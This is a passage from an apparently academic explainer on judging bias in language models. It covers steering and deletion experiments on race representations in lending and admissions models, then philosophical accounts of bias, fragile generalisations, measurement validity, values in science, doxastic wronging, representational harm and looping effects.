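The clearest of these was Qwen3 8B with hints about both race and age. Exact deletion of the race direction reduced the share of race-associated movies by 6.0 percentage points, while control changes of equal size along random directions raised it by 0.9 points. The researchers only removed the direction and added nothing, so it was already affecting the model's recommendations in normal use.

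It's less clear that the direction represents the user's race. The model may recommend movies about Black culture to a user who talks about Kwanzaa because of the topic, without inferring anything about the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. The category affecting the recommendations could be an interest in Black culture, which would make some of them reasonable. It would still be a problem if the model treated every user with that interest as Black in unrelated matters.

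### What a large push can show

In the mortgage study, the average difference between white and Black names was about 1% of the size of a typical state. A strength of 40 therefore added a change of about 40% of that size, far more than changing the name would cause.

Suppose a model approves any applicant with a score above zero, an applicant scores 1.9, and having a Black name lowers the score by 0.05. An intervention 40 times as large as that effect lowers the applicant's score by 2, so the model denies them. Without the intervention, the name would change the decision only for applicants within 0.05 of the threshold. Such an intervention could therefore reverse almost every approval even if race had almost no influence on ordinary decisions.

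The effect in normal use may even be zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that three common intervention methods, including one based on mean differences, often create states outside the range a model normally produces. Such a state may activate parts of the network that are inactive in normal use, and these may produce the behaviour the researchers expected. The change in decisions would then be real, but it would be evidence only about the artificial state.

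Swapping in values that each occur naturally can still produce an unnatural state. Suppose that a model's normal states all lie within a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues stress that an unnatural state is sometimes harmless, for example if later layers don't respond to the unnatural part, so a researcher who finds one still has to work out whether it affects the conclusion.

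There is also good evidence that the effect of steering depends on the content of a direction, and not only on its size or the damage it does to the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared mean-difference directions for various behaviours with three kinds of control, at 109 settings. The real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on its scale. The controls were random directions of the same length, directions from examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated answers as much as the real ones did. All three had average effects near zero.

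These controls also have limits. *SteerCheck* (2026) found that a direction built from shuffled labels can still point largely the same way as the real one, so the control may contain some of the effect it is meant to rule out. Even a perfect control would show only that the direction has a distinctive effect, not that the model uses it at the magnitude it normally has.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes stating the size of every push as a fraction c of the state's length:

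h′ = h + c ‖h‖ u,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. It also requires that the direction have the expected effect, that the direction for the contrasting concept reverse it, and that random directions do neither. By this standard, the mortgage experiment is incomplete. The push towards white names did not turn denials into approvals, and the placebo directions were not of equal length.

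The random control is particularly important when the suspected effect is a denial, because disrupting a model that has been told to be selective may by itself increase denials. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed a random part of a small Gemma model's state while it was deciding on college admissions, and the model then rejected every applicant.

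The differences can also vary from pair to pair in ways the average does not show. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the differences for individual pairs point in a similar direction. For race, an assessor should check whether one or two unusual names account for most of μ.

The best evidence that a model uses race in ordinary decisions comes from a model whose decisions differ by race. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma model admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. They searched the model's internal state for a set of 500 directions, out of 2,048, where swapping the values between two applicants had the same effect as swapping their names. At the best layer, the two kinds of swap led to the same decision in 85% of new cases. They had balanced the test cases, so a swap that did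 nothing would have matched about half the time.

When the researchers gave all applicants the average value along these 500 directions in the model's internal state, the differences in admission between races fell by 57% on their measure. This suggests that the directions contributed to the disparity. However, they make up about a quarter of the state, so they may include more than race. They also stopped working properly when the researchers presented the same information as a bulleted list, so a result for one application format may not hold for another.

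### Two readings of "fair outputs, biased internals"

Tripathy and Buckmann think their model is fair only because it suppresses a bias it still has. On this view, an audit of 1,500 pairs shows how the model behaves under the tested conditions, but a different request or a later change to the model could cause the bias to reappear. They recommend that regulators supplement output audits with steering tests. For example, a vendor might have to show that adding the average difference between groups does not systematically change decisions.

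Alternatively, the model may recognise the names and still treat the applicants equally, which is what a lender should want. Two different names have to produce different internal states somewhere, or the model couldn't repeat the applicant's name correctly. Noticing that a name is typically Black does not make a human underwriter biased if they decide on the finances alone. A steering test that doesn't limit how strongly it changes the model's internal state might fail any model that can tell the names apart.

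The disagreement is partly about the word "bias". Fuentes and Mueller say a model is biased if race or gender affects its internal estimate of someone's competence, whether or not its answers change. This is a reasonable use of the word, because such an estimate is already a judgement about the person. A mean difference between names is weaker evidence, since it may reflect only that the names differ. To show bias, researchers would have to show that this difference, at the size it naturally has in the model, also shifts something like perceived creditworthiness.

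So far, the evidence favors the second reading for the mortgage model. The audit replaced white names with Black ones, which changes the model's internal state only as much as the names themselves do. Neither the approval rates nor the model's confidence changed noticeably. But the audit covered only short, tidy applications with one set of names, and the steering results are a good reason to test longer documents and borderline cases.

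A useful next experiment would be to delete the racial difference at its natural size. If the model doesn't use this difference, approvals should stay the same. If one part of the model lowers approvals for applicants with Black names and another part cancels this out, disabling the second part should produce a gap in approvals without adding anything to the model. Adding large multiples of the average difference can't distinguish between these two cases.

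## Judging whether a category is accurate and supports sound inference

The dispute about the mortgage model was partly about what "bias" means, and philosophers have two competing accounts of that. Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* that typical biases are systematic departures from a genuine norm, meaning a standard that people ought to meet, such as believing what the evidence supports. A referee is biased in this sense if his mistakes keep helping the same team, but not if they are random.

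On Kelly's account, an assessor can't call a model biased without saying which norm it breaks. A model that writes "she" for 85% of American nurses meets the norm of matching the workforce but breaks the norm against adding a gender the text doesn't give. Two assessors could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model is biased. Kelly thinks this also helps explain why people accused of bias so often accuse their critics of it.

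Kelly's account of bias may be too broad. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, mentions someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", which is a systematic mistake but hardly a bias. A critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Bias*, adds the example of a referee who makes the same wrong call equally often against both teams. Kelly replies that he wants to capture the theoretically important idea, even if it doesn't fit every ordinary use of the word. The same difficulty arises with models. If a model guesses everyone's age five years too high, a statistician would call it biased, but someone looking for discrimination probably wouldn't, unless the error was larger for some groups.

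Louise Antony and Johnson use the word "bias" neutrally. Antony (2022) explains in *The Importance of Being Partial* that any finite evidence fits many conclusions, so something other than the evidence has to favour one of them. She calls that a bias. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above, which is why a shaded circle on a flat page can look like a bump.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar point about machine learning in 1980. Suppose a university describes applicants by ten yes-or-no features, which allows 1,024 kinds of applicant, and it knows whether applicants of 100 of these kinds succeeded. There are 2⁹²⁴ rules that fit all 100 results, and for any other kind of applicant, exactly half of these rules predict success, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either prediction. A prediction therefore requires a further assumption, for instance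 that similar applicants have similar results.

Johnson shows how that seemingly harmless assumption can turn into a social bias. In her example, an admissions program learns from past students who went on to successful careers in mathematics, nearly all of them men. It rejects an applicant called Mary because she is unlike them, even though nobody wrote a rule about women. Johnson compares the program with an evaluator who openly believes that women are worse at abstract thinking, and with another who sincerely supports equality but somehow finds Mary less suitable. All three get from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", but in different ways.

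If Antony and Johnson are right, no useful model can be free of bias, and the assessor should ask whether its assumptions suit the environment it works in. Antony thinks that good and bad biases often come from the same mental habits, which go wrong when injustice has shaped the facts they draw on. Rudolph and colleagues object that this view would count good science as biased. A chemist who finds that one sample of bismuth melts at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, but shouldn't generalise from one sample of wax, because wax is a name for various mixtures. It would be odd to call the chemist biased in favour of bismuth. Johnson can accept this result because she doesn't use "bias" as a criticism. Kelly objects instead, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), that many typical biases don't involve a gap between evidence and conclusion. An example is an admissions officer who rejects an applicant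 despite conclusive proof of her ability.

An assessor can use both accounts, which Johnson thinks complement each other. Her account explains why removing all bias from a model is not a sensible goal, and Kelly's explains when to object to a particular bias.

### False, fragile and robust generalisations

Rudolph and colleagues apply Kelly's account to group generalisations. In their example, Bob believes that elderly people are generally bad with computers, so he concludes that his elderly colleague Jan is bad with them and tries to help her join a video call. Rudolph and colleagues distinguish three types of bias by what might be wrong with the generalisation.

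A generalization about a group may be false, as the claim that elderly people are worse with computers than the young would be if both groups were equally good with them. It may also get the number wrong, like a claim that 80% of Americans can't reliably score above 450 on the math part of the SAT, a college entrance test, when the true share is 30%. A model makes this kind of error when its training data misrepresent the population.

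A generalisation may also be true but fragile, meaning that it holds only under particular conditions. Suppose elderly people in the United States are bad with computers, while those in Europe are excellent with them. The generalisation about Americans would then be a poor guide to the abilities of Jan, an elderly person who has just moved there from Europe. If teenage girls do worse than boys at mathematics because of sexist practices, the difference would disappear if those practices ended. A model that relies on a fragile generalisation describes its data correctly but fails in new circumstances.

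Finally, a generalisation may be true and robust but still objectionable to use on a person. Women are on average shorter than men, for biological reasons. But if Bob leaves Jan off the basketball team because women are shorter on average, he seems to treat her unfairly. This example doesn't isolate the moral objection, because Bob's reasoning is also poor. He could easily find out how tall Jan is or watch her play, and the average height of women is weak evidence of one person's skill. A better test would be a case in which group membership was the best evidence available.

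### Munton on fragile generalisations

The idea of fragility comes from Munton (2019). In *Beyond accuracy*, she asks what could be wrong with believing an accurate statistic about a group. She answers that a statistic can be accurate without being projectable, meaning that one can reliably extend it to new cases. A person who believes a statistic also has some implicit idea of the circumstances in which it would hold. If that idea is wrong, the person will make mistakes when applying the statistic, even though the number is right.

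*Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, Hear This Idea's write-up of an interview with Munton, gives the example that most Dalmatians in Britain are infertile because their owners have them spayed. Someone who knows only the statistic might tell a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed, since it is almost certainly infertile already. The statistic is correct, but it doesn't apply to unspayed dogs.

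Researchers already ask whether a result generalises, which usually means whether it holds in other existing places. Jan's move from Europe raises only this question. Projectability also covers whether the result would hold in circumstances that exist nowhere, such as a society that expects the same of boys and girls, and the mathematics example raises this second question.

People can also project too little from a category. Older people may sprint more slowly partly because nobody expects them to run fast, but they would still be slower without those low expectations. Assuming that all group differences are social is therefore as much a guess as assuming that they are all innate.

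A language model also has to apply a statistic only where it holds. An assessor can test this by changing the setting in the prompt, for example by asking for a story about a nurse in another country, another century or an invented society. If the model writes "she" equally often in all of them, it is applying the American proportion of women among nurses too broadly.

Emerick and Hildebrand set a stricter requirement in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds*. They think that nobody is justified in extending a pattern observed in a social group to new cases until they can explain why it holds and have reason to believe that the same conditions apply to those cases. Copper will expand when heated almost anywhere. But if every man who has entered a room so far was a third son, the next one probably won't be, unless something explains the pattern, such as a meeting of a society for third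 sons. Social groups need particular care because they change over time and their members react to being classified. For example, students may do badly because a teacher expects them to.

This requirement seems too strict for short-term predictions. A hospital can safely predict that most of next month's applicants for nursing jobs will be women without knowing why. The requirement makes more sense when conditions are about to change, or when the prediction will itself affect the outcome. If the police watch one racial group more closely, they will record more of its crimes, and the records will seem to justify the closer watch. Emerick and Hildebrand contrast this with affirmative action, which also relies on statistics about race. Its supporters predict only that inequalities will continue if nobody acts, and they propose to change the conditions that produced the data, whereas racial profiling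 helps to maintain them.

### Which data support which finding

An assessor applying the three types to a model first has to turn the generalisation into a number. For "Nurses are women", the number can be the share of women among the nurses the model writes about. The generalisation might mean that most nurses are women, that nearly all are, or only that nurses are women more often than other workers are. Some generalisations, like the one about mosquitoes and West Nile virus, don't depend on a percentage.

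The assessor can then compare this number with the base rate, which is the actual share in the population the model will be used on. Trakas (2025) explains in *Introduction to the book symposium*, an account of Katherine Puddifoot's work on stereotypes, that an accurate stereotype has to match such base rates, not merely reflect some aspect of reality. The assessor also cannot assume that a stereotype is false. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, points out that if all beliefs about groups were inaccurate, it would be wrong to believe that two groups differ and also wrong to believe that they don't.

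| Finding | Evidence for it | Where the data run out |
|---|---|---|
| False | The model's figure differs from the base rate by more than the margin of error | Official figures may miss informal work or smaller groups |
| True but fragile | The base rate differs between countries, decades or age groups, or changes after a policy does | A pattern found everywhere may depend on conditions found everywhere |
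| True and robust | The base rate stays about the same under very different conditions, and a known cause explains why | Nobody has data on societies that never existed |

It's much easier to show that a generalisation is fragile than robust. One country without the pattern is enough to show fragility, if its statistics measure the same thing. But if the pattern appears in every country, the cause could be biology or a form of discrimination that exists in all of them. An experiment would rarely settle this, because researchers can't raise a comparison group in a society without expectations about gender. In such cases the assessor should report that the generalisation is true so far as anyone has measured, and that its robustness is unknown.

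A model can also have more than one of these problems, for instance by exaggerating a fragile pattern. Matching the base rate doesn't guarantee good judgements about individuals. GPT-4's pronoun errors on unambiguous sentences would still have been errors even if its figures for each job had been perfect.

### A worked case: dentists in two countries

Suppose that 80% of dentists in country A are women, but only 30% in country B. Suppose also that a model trained mostly on text from A makes 80% of the dentists in its stories women, wherever the story is set.

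The generalisation is accurate for country A but off by 50 percentage points for country B. If the two countries have the same number of dentists, women make up 55% of the total, and a developer might adjust the model to that figure. The model would then match the combined statistics but be wrong by 25 points in each country. The assessor therefore has to decide which population matters before checking whether the model's figure is accurate.

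Country B also shows that the pattern is fragile, since dentistry can be a mostly male profession. The pattern may be changing within A too. Suppose that women make up 95% of the older half of A's dentists and 65% of the younger half. Women are still 80% of dentists overall, but the model is already wrong about young dentists. If women continue to make up 65% of new dentists, their overall share will eventually fall to about 65%.

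The next step is to look for an explanation. Perhaps A's state clinics used to pay badly, so men chose other work, and pay has since risen. In that case, the 80% figure reflects a pay policy that no longer exists. An assessor can apply it to A's current dentists as a group, but not to those who trained after pay rose. The assessor also can't apply it to a third country without knowing how that country trains and pays its dentists.

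The error may not matter much in a story, but it would if a dental school in A used such a model to predict which applicants were likely to become dentists. The model would give men lower scores, the school would admit fewer of them, and its records would later seem to confirm the prediction.

Before relying on any of this, the assessor should check that both countries' statistics define "dentist" the same way. If A's statistics count dental assistants, who are mostly women, as dentists, much of the difference between the countries may come from the definition.

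### Whether a label measures what its name says

That last check concerns validity, which is whether a label measures what its name says. Mistakes here can make a false generalisation look true. Mussgnug's *AI Operationalism* discusses developers who treat a concept and one way of measuring it as the same thing. A well-known example is a health program that should give extra care to the patients who need it most but measures need by the cost of their past care.

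Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but one has 20% lower costs because its insurance pays for less treatment. A model that predicted costs perfectly would rank this group as less in need of care, and a test against the cost data would find no error. To find the problem, the assessor needs a second measure of need. If patients from the two groups have the same costs but those in one group have more chronic illnesses, cost understates that group's need.

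Mussgnug's main example is poverty. In 2015, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues asked about 900 mobile phone users in Rwanda about their possessions, combined the answers into a wealth index, and trained a model to predict this index from phone records. Its predictions for whole districts had a correlation of 0.92 with a national survey. This is good evidence that phone records can predict the index. But the article described the result as predicting poverty, and being poor in Berlin differs from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa. Aid programmes also need different measures for planning over decades and for getting help to people quickly.

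Other researchers have attributed such confusions to naivety or carelessness, and recommend that computer scientists learn more about measurement. Mussgnug thinks the confusion can also benefit the people who make it. If they call the output "poverty", it seems relevant to policy, and they don't have to show that the index captures what policymakers need. Mussgnug still sees some value in limited and responsible use of the practice. One paper, for example, states that "poverty" will mean a particular international index throughout, so readers can at least judge whether that index suits their purpose.

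The same check applies to categories that researchers find inside a model. The probe for white patients classified many patients correctly, but it had a validity problem because it responded to Russian speakers. An assessor should therefore establish what a label measures before deciding whether a generalisation based on that label is false, fragile or robust.

### Whether such judgements can be free of values

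In a 2018 survey, 40% of Americans thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that this is impossible even in principle. Since data alone never determine a conclusion, developers need further standards for choosing between models. Defenders of value-free science accept this but want to exclude moral and political values and allow only standards that help find the truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories.

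Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that nobody can separate the two kinds of standard. One version of the argument is about justification. Longino proposes rival standards, such as novelty, which favours theories that differ from accepted ones. If the accepted theories were developed in a sexist society, the choice between novelty and consistency with those theories is partly political. A developer who always prefers consistency is therefore making a partly political choice, perhaps without noticing.

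The other version is about what a standard means in practice. The sleeping pill Ambien went on sale in the United States in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, research found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. One dose for everyone was simpler, but Johnson points out that it treated men's bodies as the standard.

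A defender of value-free science could rightly reply that the dose was just inaccurate, and that better science corrected it without help from politics. But researchers can only correct a difference they look for, and accuracy on average can hide a large error for one group. The example is better evidence that values affect which errors people notice than that simplicity is itself a political value.

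A further argument concerns the risk of being wrong. Suppose that a court uses a model to estimate the probability p that a defendant will reoffend. Let w be the harm of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and m the harm of releasing someone who does. Detention has the lower expected harm only if

p > w / (w + m).

If wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad, the threshold for detention is 0.5. If wrongful detention is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. Data about reoffending can't determine which harm is worse. Developers could avoid this choice by having the model report only the probability, but Johnson thinks that restricting models to such calculations would leave them with implausibly few uses. Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as reoffending and which data to use.

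According to Brown's *For Values in Science*, most philosophers who work on the value-free ideal now reject it, although new defences keep appearing. If values are unavoidable, an assessor needs a way to tell their legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. Otherwise a developer could defend any distortion as a choice of values.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* compares several ways to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of values in machine learning. Some people approve or reject particular values, for example by requiring fairness, but societies disagree about which values matter most. Others allow any value that leaves the model's performance intact, which ignores harms that the performance score doesn't measure. People can also consider the role a value plays, whether a choice meets the standards that others expect, or whether the whole institution behind the research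 is sound.

The paper proposes judging all these approaches by whether they produce models that are adequate for their purpose. An adequate model must fit its subject, its users, the methods available and the background conditions. Requiring equal outcomes for every group, for example, may suit some purposes but not medical diagnosis, because some diseases are more common in some groups. The proposal is sensible, but it moves much of the disagreement to the choice of purpose. A lender and its customers may want different things from the same model. The paper allows an assessor to reject a purpose outright, but that again requires a moral judgement.

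The most practical rule for judging accuracy comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, whom the paper cites. She allows values to determine how much evidence a conclusion needs, but not to replace evidence in deciding whether to accept or reject it. An assessor may therefore demand much stronger evidence for a generalisation that affects hiring than for one that affects bedtime stories. A developer may also decide that half of the dentists in the model's fiction should be women, because that is a choice about what the model ought to write. But if a user asks what percentage of dentists in country B are women, the model should give the actual figure, 30%.

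## Judging whether a category wrongs or harms people

Rudolph and colleagues noted that applying even a true and robust generalisation to a person can be objectionable. If people in one neighbourhood default on loans more often, a lender's model that lowers every resident's score is accurate about the neighbourhood as a whole, but a careful borrower who lives there still seems to have a complaint. Philosophers disagree about what that complaint is. They also distinguish harming someone from wronging them. A fair competition harms the loser without wronging them, and some philosophers think a prejudiced thought can wrong a person who never finds out about it.

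### Beliefs that wrong a person

In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) argue that people can wrong each other by what they believe. In one of their examples, someone at a reception spills wine on the sleeve of a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. The alcoholic's spouse smells the wine and concludes that the alcoholic is drinking again. The spouse has some evidence, but the belief still hurts. An apology for not asking first, or for letting the belief show, would seem incomplete if the spouse still held the belief. Basu and Schroeder conclude that the belief itself is a wrong, separate from any wrong in its causes or effects.

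In another of their examples, a member of an elite club in Washington mistook John Hope Franklin, a fellow member who was Black, for staff. Nearly all the club's members were white and nearly all its staff were Black, so the belief had good statistical support.

Basu and Schroeder accept that a belief wrongs nobody if it meets every standard for knowledge except truth, so they don't think people should ignore good evidence. They explain the club case by arguing that the moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. A 95% probability might be enough to believe that it will rain, but not to believe that a Black man at a club is a waiter.

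*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) applies this idea to models. Its main example is COMPAS, software that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. Ma and Valton disagree about whether the score would have wronged Borden even if nobody had seen or used it. They also leave open whether the wrongdoer would be the software, its developers or the people who deployed it. The case is a poor test of whether accurate beliefs can wrong people, because Borden's score may have been inaccurate.

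Ma and Valton count a state as a belief if it disposes a system to reason and act as though something were true. Crediting software with beliefs may seem odd, and they would accept the term "belief-like" instead. If a model represents Black and white names differently but this never affects its answers, the difference would hardly count as a belief by this standard.

Enoch and Spectre give the main reply in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. Suppose the spouse doesn't conclude that there was a relapse, but raises the estimated probability of one from 10% to 80%. This hurts for much the same reason as the belief would, yet a stricter standard for belief doesn't rule it out. It's also hard to see how morality could justify keeping the estimate at 10% when the smell of wine is relevant evidence. The objection is particularly serious for models, since many output a probability and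 leave the conclusion to someone else.

Ma and Valton's partial answer is to demand more evidence behind the same probability. They suggest, for example, that a 75% chance of prostate cancer should rest on more tests than a 75% chance of flu. This is sensible advice for developers, but it concerns how carefully to investigate, and Enoch and Spectre already agree that people can owe each other careful investigation.

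Enoch and Spectre also think that the club member's belief fails ordinary standards of evidence. The statistics make it probable that this particular man is staff only if he is typical of the Black people in the building. Suppose there are 40 of them, 38 staff and two members, and all but two of the staff wear uniforms. A Black person chosen at random has a 95% chance of being staff, but one without a uniform has only a 50% chance. Enoch and Spectre suspect that people often overlook such evidence because of racist attitudes. In that case, the attitude is immoral and the belief may humiliate its target, but the belief is not a further wrong.

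This leaves little disagreement about a well-supported belief reached after a proper search. Basu and Schroeder think it wrongs nobody because it meets even the raised standard, and Enoch and Spectre think no belief is a wrong in itself. But some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong someone however good the evidence is. Enoch and Spectre reply that nobody can coherently think, "The evidence shows that my friend behaved shamefully, but I refuse to believe it on moral grounds." Besides, most people want their friends to look at the evidence and find them innocent.

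In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2020) separates the claim that morality affects how much evidence a belief needs from the claim that beliefs can wrong people. She bases the second claim on the role of belief in relationships, so it is hard to extend to a credit model, which does not have a relationship with the applicant like the one between spouses. It fits a companion chatbot somewhat better.

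Privacy is a harder case for Basu and Schroeder. A model might correctly infer from a conversation that a user is gay, and many users would object even if the evidence was excellent. Basu and Schroeder accept that, on their view, people have no right against others knowing things about them. They argue that privacy covers more than knowledge, since publishing someone's stolen nude photographs violates their privacy even if there are so many fakes online that no viewer can know which are real. But this doesn't explain why a well-supported inference would be acceptable. An assessor can object to such an inference as an invasion of privacy without deciding whether beliefs can wrong people.

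### Treating people as individuals

The careful borrower might instead complain that the lender judged the neighbourhood and not the person. Sabera makes this argument about COMPAS and similar tools in *Beyond “Fairness”*. She thinks they infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate can't fix this. She relies on negative retributivism, roughly the view that nobody should be punished more than they deserve. If a judge lengthens a sentence because similar people went on to reoffend, the defendant is punished for something they haven't done, however accurate the prediction is.

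Nearly every judgement about a person involves generalising. A lender who looks only at an applicant's own missed payments still relies on how other people with missed payments behaved. If generalising were wrong in itself, nobody could lend, hire or diagnose without doing wrong. Ignoring a group can also hurt its members, as it hurt women when the recommended dose of Ambien was the same for both sexes.

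Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) avoids this difficulty by arguing that the requirement allows generalisation but demands respect for people's autonomy. Roughly, this means taking seriously that people shape their own lives. A lender could then use neighbourhood statistics, but would also have to give proper weight to what the applicant had done.

Another interpretation requires only the right kind and amount of evidence about the person. The two interpretations can lead to different verdicts. For example, an insurer that replaced postcodes with genetic tests would have much more evidence about each customer, but none of it would be about the customer's choices.

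An assessor can partly test whether a model gives applicants' own records enough weight by adding the same personal information to applications from different groups. If ten years of punctual payments raises the score by 15 points for applicants from one neighbourhood but by 3 points for those from another, the model is probably giving the second group's records too little weight, unless their scores were already near the maximum.

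Treating people more individually isn't always fairer, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airports, which screen everyone's bags although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Many people think this is fair because it ignores these differences, and that extra checks for "high-risk" passengers might be unfair.

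### Demeaning portrayal and erasure

A bedtime story can portray a group badly even though it isn't about a real person. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, distinguishes allocative harms, such as losing money, from representational harms, such as stereotyping or erasing a group. The ImageNet label "failure, loser" on a photograph of a child demeans the child directly. The set of stories in which only 2% of the animals were female comes closer to erasure, even if no single story is objectionable.

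Voice assistants are an example of a demeaning pattern that designers chose. Fellows (2023), in *Making Up a Mimic*, recounts how people compared Apple's Siri to the murderous computer in the Terminator films on the day it launched in 2011. According to the researcher Andrea Guzman, whom Fellows cites, Apple had anticipated such fears and designed Siri to seem submissive, partly by making it female. Other companies also released female assistants. The complaint is that these products associate women with taking orders, even if every answer is polite and correct.

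Nino and Lisi, in *Rethinking Bias and Fairness in AI Through the Lens of Gender Studies*, are more concerned with erasure. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that gender categories exercise power over how people act as well as describing them. If a form offers only "male" and "female", a nonbinary applicant must give a false answer or none, even when the model treats the two answers identically.

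It's often unclear who gets to decide whether a portrayal is demeaning. Some labels are insulting on any reasonable interpretation, but a statistical pattern seldom is. One story about a female nurse insults nobody, but readers may disagree about whether a thousand such stories are demeaning. Critics who say the stories change what readers think of women need evidence of that change, and those who object to what the stories express need to explain whose interpretation counts.

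Erasure isn't always bad for the people erased. Nino and Lisi themselves warn that identifying people can expose them to discrimination and surveillance. Records that let an auditor check how a company treats its gay employees could also help a hostile employer identify those employees.

### Unequal shares and unequal standing

Most research on fairness in machine learning is about whether benefits and burdens are equally distributed. One example is the dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, computer scientists then showed that an imperfect tool generally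 can't be fair in both senses if the groups reoffend at different rates.

For example, suppose that in both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low-risk do. If half of group A reoffends, the tool must label 750 of every 1,000 members high-risk, including 300 of the 500 who don't reoffend, or 60%. If 30% of group B reoffends, the tool must label 250 of every 1,000 members high-risk, including 100 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or about 14%. Among people who don't reoffend, members of group A are therefore about four times as likely to be labelled high-risk, even though each label carries the same reoffending rate in both groups.

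Kong points out that both sides of the dispute were comparing shares of a burden. Such comparisons can't explain what is wrong with a demeaning picture when nobody is denied a loan or a job because of it. Kong therefore adds relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people relate to each other as equals and no group ranks above another. On this view, a stereotype is wrong because it helps keep some groups ranked above others.

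Kong draws on the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Iris Marion Young, who describe this kind of inequality as systematic, institutional and durable. A single act of discrimination against someone with green eyes doesn't create such inequality, and neither does an insurance model that wrongly charges owners of red cars more, which Kong regards mainly as an economic mistake.

A social ranking can affect a model that seems neutral. A study of Uber drivers attributed the pay gap between men and women to experience, speed and location, and concluded that discrimination was not the cause. Kong reports a reply by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan that women may have less experience because harassment drives them off the platform, drive more slowly because people judge aggressive women harshly, and avoid well-paid areas because they feel unsafe there. Uber's system could therefore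 pay women less because of their lower standing, even without using gender.

A lender can't hand out respect as it hands out loans. It could approve equal shares of both groups and still send one of them insulting letters, which a comparison of approval rates would not reveal. This holds even if, as one could object, respect is just another good to distribute equally, which would make the difference between relational and distributive equality partly verbal.

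Relational equality also doesn't cover every complaint. The owner of a red car who pays too much has been treated unfairly, although people with red cars have no lower standing than anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some complaints involve no comparison between groups, because a person may have received less than they were due. Unequal standing is better for explaining why some errors are worse than others.

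To judge standing, an assessor has to look beyond the model. Narayanan (2026), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues that it is at best unclear how the statistical properties of algorithms relate to what happens to people, and that assessors need to examine the organisations that use the algorithms. With the same risk score, one defendant might go to jail and another might get a place in a support programme.

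### Looping effects

The objections so far take the groups as given, but people also change in response to how others classify them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. Experts define a kind of person, and the people they classify learn about the definition and may start to fit it or may reject it. Either way, what the experts observe changes, and eventually the classification does too.

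In Hacking's best-known example, which Fellows retells, doctors began to classify people as homosexual in the late nineteenth century and for a time controlled what the word meant. Gay people later organised, protested and turned a diagnosis of deviance into a fairly neutral description. A category that was accurate when a model learned it may therefore become inaccurate, partly because of how people have responded to it.

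Lena Wang, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge (not the Wang who wrote *Identities are not Interchangeable*), argues in the abstract of a conference talk that models can revise social categories as well as repeat them (Wang 2026). According to Wang, some deep learning models construct social concepts when they make predictions, and these differ from human concepts because developing a model involves unavoidable trade-offs. The new concepts can then replace people's own. This may damage the shared ideas and stories through which people understand themselves, and it can change who they are by changing how they think of themselves.

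At the university that wanted to predict which applicants would exceed a 3.0 grade average, for example, staff might gradually come to mean "likely to exceed 3.0" when they call a student promising. Applicants might then choose easier courses, and a student whose grades suffered because of a job might conclude that she had no promise. The first part of Lena Wang's argument is plausible, since developers do choose what to predict partly for convenience. The claim that people adopt the model's concept is less certain, because a loan officer can use a credit score every day without coming to think that "trustworthy" means having a high score.

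Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model takes part in the loop or merely passes on other people's classifications. Beyer (2025), in *Social Construction in the Age of AI*, argues that current models take part directly, because people classify them, for example as therapists or companions, and the models classify people in return. Beyer bases this argument on models' observable behaviour, such as responding to context and talking about language itself, and on the risk that regulators who regard models as passive will underestimate their influence. Beyer does not claim that models are conscious.

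Fellows takes nearly the opposite view. She calls AI tools mimics, which seem to respond to labels as people do but can't accept or resist them. She thinks their mimicry slows the human loop, because a person who objects to a label is arguing with a tool that can only repeat it.

Both may be partly right, depending on the timescale. Current chatbots can drop a label when a user objects, which counts against the claim that they only repeat. But the correction may not reach other users until the developer retrains the model, and it may not last even for the user who made it. An assessor can correct a label and check whether the correction lasts, first in the same conversation and then in a new one.

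### What would count as evidence of an effect

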